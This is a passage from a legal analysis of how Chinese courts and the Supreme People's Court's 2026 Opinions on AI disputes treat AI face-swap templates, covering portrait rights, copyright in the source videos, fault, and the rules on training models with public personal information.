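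The production company argued that the resemblance was a coincidence. It said that it had never entered a prompt relating to the actress, that some resemblance was statistically likely, and that it had caused no harm because it removed the material soon after she complained. The court found that two segments used face-swapping technology. The company blamed technical problems for its failure to reproduce its AI process, and it had nothing else to support its account.

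Judge Zhao Qi said that the segments strongly resembled the actress, and that a slightly different face still infringes the portrait right if the public can recognise the person. Online comments naming the actress showed that viewers had recognised her. Cao does not describe how the character's face differed from hers.

This is the same test that Liao failed, applied to a face that had changed much less. The test could still help a performer if a clumsy swap left enough of her face in a template for viewers to recognise her. She could then collect comments as evidence, as long as the commenters recognised her and not just her video.

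The platform said it had lawfully acquired the distribution rights and had played no part in making the drama. The court held it liable anyway because it had not reviewed the content. A licence from the producer did not replace the actress's consent.

In Cheng v Sun, Sun used software to redraw Cheng's whole profile photo as an anime picture, but members of a photography chat group still recognised her, partly from the conversation. The Beijing Internet Court also found that the picture had damaged her reputation, because it exposed the figure's chest and led to crude remarks in the group. Sun kept making pictures after Cheng repeatedly told him to stop. Cheng claimed damages for economic loss and mental harm, but the court awarded them only for mental harm.

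Sun's software altered Cheng's features without replacing them with another real person's. This is why Cheng's portrait claim succeeded and Liao's did not, even though an anime drawing looks less like a photograph of its subject than a template does. The conversation also mattered. Similarly, if an app listed a template under the performer's name, or left her account name visible in the picture, users might connect the figure with her despite the new face. If they did, she would have a stronger portrait claim than Liao had.

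### A claim to the video itself

The Shanghai case is the closest to Liao's on its facts. A photographer named Chen had filmed 13 short videos of people in historical costume. A developer used AI to replace the faces and offered the results through an applet, a small program that runs inside a larger app. Users could view and download the altered videos, according to CMS's *Anonymised individual v Anonymised applet developer, 29 April 2024* (2026).

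Chen relied on the right of communication through information networks, which in Chinese copyright law covers making a work available online. The Jiading court held that the altered videos were substantially similar to the originals because they kept the scenes, movements and other elements. It rejected the developer's defences of fair use and technological neutrality, noting that the applet earned money from advertising and memberships. The court awarded 7,500 yuan and neither side appealed, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC's 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025).

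Liao's portrait claim failed because elements such as costume, lighting and camera cuts do not identify a performer. Many of these elements helped Chen, because a photographer's choices about how to film them can make a video original, and replacing the face leaves most of those choices in place. The Beijing court had left any claim over creative work to the relevant rights holder, and the Shanghai ruling shows how such a claim can succeed.

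However, it only helps a performer who owns the copyright. If a studio or photographer owns it, they receive the damages and the performer must rely on her own rights. The award was also small, at about 577 yuan per video. But the Shanghai judgment has more standing as an example than Liao's, because the Supreme People's Court chose it as a typical case in April 2025 and has not chosen Liao's.

### The legal force of the 2026 Opinions

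The Supreme People's Court issued its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), or Opinions on AI disputes, on 7 September 2026. The 24 articles cover matters from face-swapping and voice cloning to self-driving cars. Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the court, called them the court's first rules for deciding AI cases, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026).

The Opinions are a judicial policy document, which ranks below legislation and formal judicial interpretations. Their number, Fa Fa [2026] No. 10, is consistent with that status, since the court numbers its judicial interpretations in a separate series, Fa Shi. In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon Law and not the judge in the actress's case, explains that the Opinions create no new law but guide courts in applying existing statutes and carry significant practical authority.

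A judge hearing a case like Liao's would still need to base the judgment on the Civil Code or the Personal Information Protection Law, but could use the Opinions to explain how those laws apply. The Opinions do not reopen Liao's case, but in a new suit they would probably influence the court more than the judgment in her case, because the Supreme People's Court issued them to all lower courts.

### Whether Article 4 changes the portrait result

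Article 4 of the Opinions deals with face-swapping. A person can claim infringement of their portrait right if someone, without consent, uses AI to process their name or portrait, generates a virtual digital figure from which others can identify them, and uses or publicises it. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes the rule as a ban on creating or distributing recognisable replicas. The Chinese text is narrower, because it covers creating a figure only if the figure is also used or publicised.

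Liao's case would meet most of these conditions. The operator had no consent, its software processed footage of her, and it published the result. But the Beijing court found that the public would see somebody else in the templates, so the figure did not identify her. Given that finding, Article 4 does not change the ruling on her portrait rights.

She would still have two arguments. Article 4 does not specify who must be able to recognise the person, so a court could choose a performer's followers as the audience, or vary the audience as Ruan proposes. She could also argue that putting her footage through the software was already a use of her portrait, which the article does not expressly rule out.

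The Opinions weaken the second argument. Article 4 expressly mentions using a person's voice as training material, but still requires that the synthetic voice be recognisable. If the Supreme People's Court had wanted to make the unauthorised input an infringement in itself, Article 4 was an obvious place to do so. Its approach supports the Beijing court's decision to judge the portrait claim by the finished template.

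Article 4 also covers damage to reputation, as in Cheng v Sun, but again only if others can identify the person from the figure or voice.

### Faster remedies and the protection for AI providers

Article 8 of the Opinions explains how courts should use injunctions to stop infringements of personality rights before they do lasting harm. Si Yanli, deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, gave the example of a victim whose face was swapped into sexual material. If the victim can show that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, a court can order both the user and the AI provider to act, China Youth Daily reported.

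An ordinary costume template would be a harder case, because money can compensate the performer for the operator's profits and strangers would not recognise her. Her best argument would be that members keep downloading clips that a court could not recall later.

Article 7 gives generative AI providers some protection when their systems automatically generate content that infringes someone's personality rights, but they are liable if they fail to act promptly after the victim notifies them. Court officials explained that providers cannot check every result or foresee what users will enter, according to Yicai's *被AI换脸、遭遇“网络开盒”怎么办？* (2026).

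That reason does not apply to an operator that picks the footage and makes the template before any user is involved. The Beijing Internet Court took a similar view in its AI companion case, where users of an app built virtual versions of a celebrity. It refused to treat the company as a neutral technical service because the company's rules and algorithms had organised and encouraged what users did. A template operator has even more control over the content.

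### Who must prove fault

Under Article 3, a claimant in an AI case must prove the defendant's fault unless a statute presumes fault or imposes liability without it. Zhao reports that the Supreme People's Court did not want too much liability to discourage innovation while the industry is young.

This default does not affect Liao's successful claim, because the Personal Information Protection Law already presumes fault. Only her portrait claim would fall under the default, and fault would be easy to prove because an operator that selects a performer's videos and replaces her face can hardly claim it did not know it was using a real person's image.

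The rule matters more for the company that supplied the swapping service. The presumption of fault applies only to processors, and a contractor is not one. A performer who sued the supplier would therefore probably have to prove fault. Under Article 3, judges should consider what precautions a company took and what was technically possible. A supplier that never saw where the videos came from could use these factors in its defence.

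### Whether making a template is model training

Article 6 covers personal information that people have published themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public. Training an AI model on it generally does not infringe their rights if the use stays within a reasonable scope and they have not expressly refused. If the processing has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, the company must obtain consent as the law requires.

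Training means adjusting a model's internal values, or parameters, on many examples so that it performs better on new material. To make a template, an operator normally runs footage through an already trained model, which produces a new video and leaves the model unchanged. On the ordinary meaning of the words, making a template is not model training, so Article 6 does not apply.

Some face-swapping techniques involve training a model on the performer's footage. Early deepfake software, for example, had to train on many pictures of both people before it could swap their faces. The Beijing court described a process that took the new face from a still picture, which suggests a general model that needed no training on Liao. An operator or its supplier might also keep the footage and later train the software on it to improve it.

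Even so, Article 6 would not have protected the operator in Liao's case, because the notice on the videos looks like an express refusal. The article would also cover only the training, so the operator would still have to justify making and selling the templates.

Article 6 may still indirectly influence cases about templates. In *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, the intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (2026) points out that the Personal Information Protection Law already allowed reasonable use of public information, and that the Opinions apply this rule to training. The article lists factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the purpose, the sensitivity of the information, the setting in which the person published it and the uses they could reasonably expect. A judge could consider the same factors when an operator makes a template from a video without a notice, and the last factor would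 probably favour the performer.

The rule puts the burden of objecting on the person who posted the video. Liu Xiaochun writes in *已公开个人信息保护和利用的规则建构* (2022) that the law on public information reduces a person's power of decision to a right to opt out. If a model has already been trained on the video, an objection may achieve little. China Youth Daily's *当AI吞下海量个人数据 隐私保护遇上新考题* (2026) reports that Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told a forum in September 2026 that information is very hard to remove once it has become part of a model. A template, by contrast, is a separate file, so an operator can delete it from the catalogue when a performer objects.

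### Whether a face in a public video is always sensitive

Under Article 6, the sensitivity of the information is one factor in deciding what is reasonable. The Personal Information Protection Law is stricter because it requires separate consent to process sensitive information, such as biometric data. If a face in a public video always counts as biometric information, a company probably could not train on it under Article 6 without asking the person for consent.

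You describes two ways to read the law. Under the first, faces and voices are biometric information, so Article 6 cannot replace separate consent. Under the second, the classification depends on the use. A photo displayed as an ordinary picture, which nobody can use to verify identity, is ordinary personal information. It becomes sensitive if a company uses it for face-scan verification, or if the use could harm the person's dignity. You's example of the latter is the function in xAI's chatbot Grok that put women into swimwear.

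In its commentary on the Opinions, which You summarises, the Supreme People's Court said that requiring consent for all public information would create great technical and commercial obstacles to training. It also said that developers must take more care with sensitive information, including faces, and that judges should assess the risk in each case and respect the person's true wishes. A platform that trained on users' posts after promising not to might exceed a reasonable scope of use.

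You concludes that the court favours the second reading but cannot say so openly because the statute is clear. That may go too far, because the court, in You's own summary, lists facial information as an example of sensitive information, which fits the first reading. The commentary seems to classify facial information strictly but relax the rule on consent, asking judges to assess risk where the statute calls for separate consent. You is right that this is hard to reconcile with the law.

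Legal scholars had already disagreed about how much weight to give context. Wang Liming (2022), in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题*, argues that courts should rely mainly on the statutory standard and use context as a supplement. Wang Yuan (2022), in *敏感个人信息的概念界定与要素判断*, prefers to weigh five factors: the person concerned, the processor, any third parties, the nature of the information and the purpose of the processing.

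Liao's case could be decided differently under the two approaches. Wang Liming's approach gives more weight to the statute's mention of biometric information, and the software did measure her face. Under Wang Yuan's approach, the operator could argue that Liao made her living by showing her face in public and that it had no interest in verifying her identity. Liao could reply that the operator sold her footage to members who might use it in ways she would never accept. A sexualised template would be easier to classify as sensitive under either approach, because the threat to dignity is part of the statutory definition.

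You doubts that a purpose-based test would work for large models. A developer might say that it collects faces only to learn what human features generally look like, but the trained model could easily match a face to a name and generate new expressions for that person. You suspects that some companies merely block such results at the output stage. For example, one leading Chinese video model generated Hollywood stars freely on its first day and stopped the next, after film companies protested.

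The industry's argument for flexibility is based on scale, so it has little force for face-swap templates. Gai Weilin, deputy general manager of Chang'an Communication Technology, told the September forum that asking every user for consent was unrealistic when training on data from the whole internet, and that getting separate consent for sensitive information was even harder. A face-swap operator chooses each video individually, often from an account with the performer's name on it, and can message her before using it.
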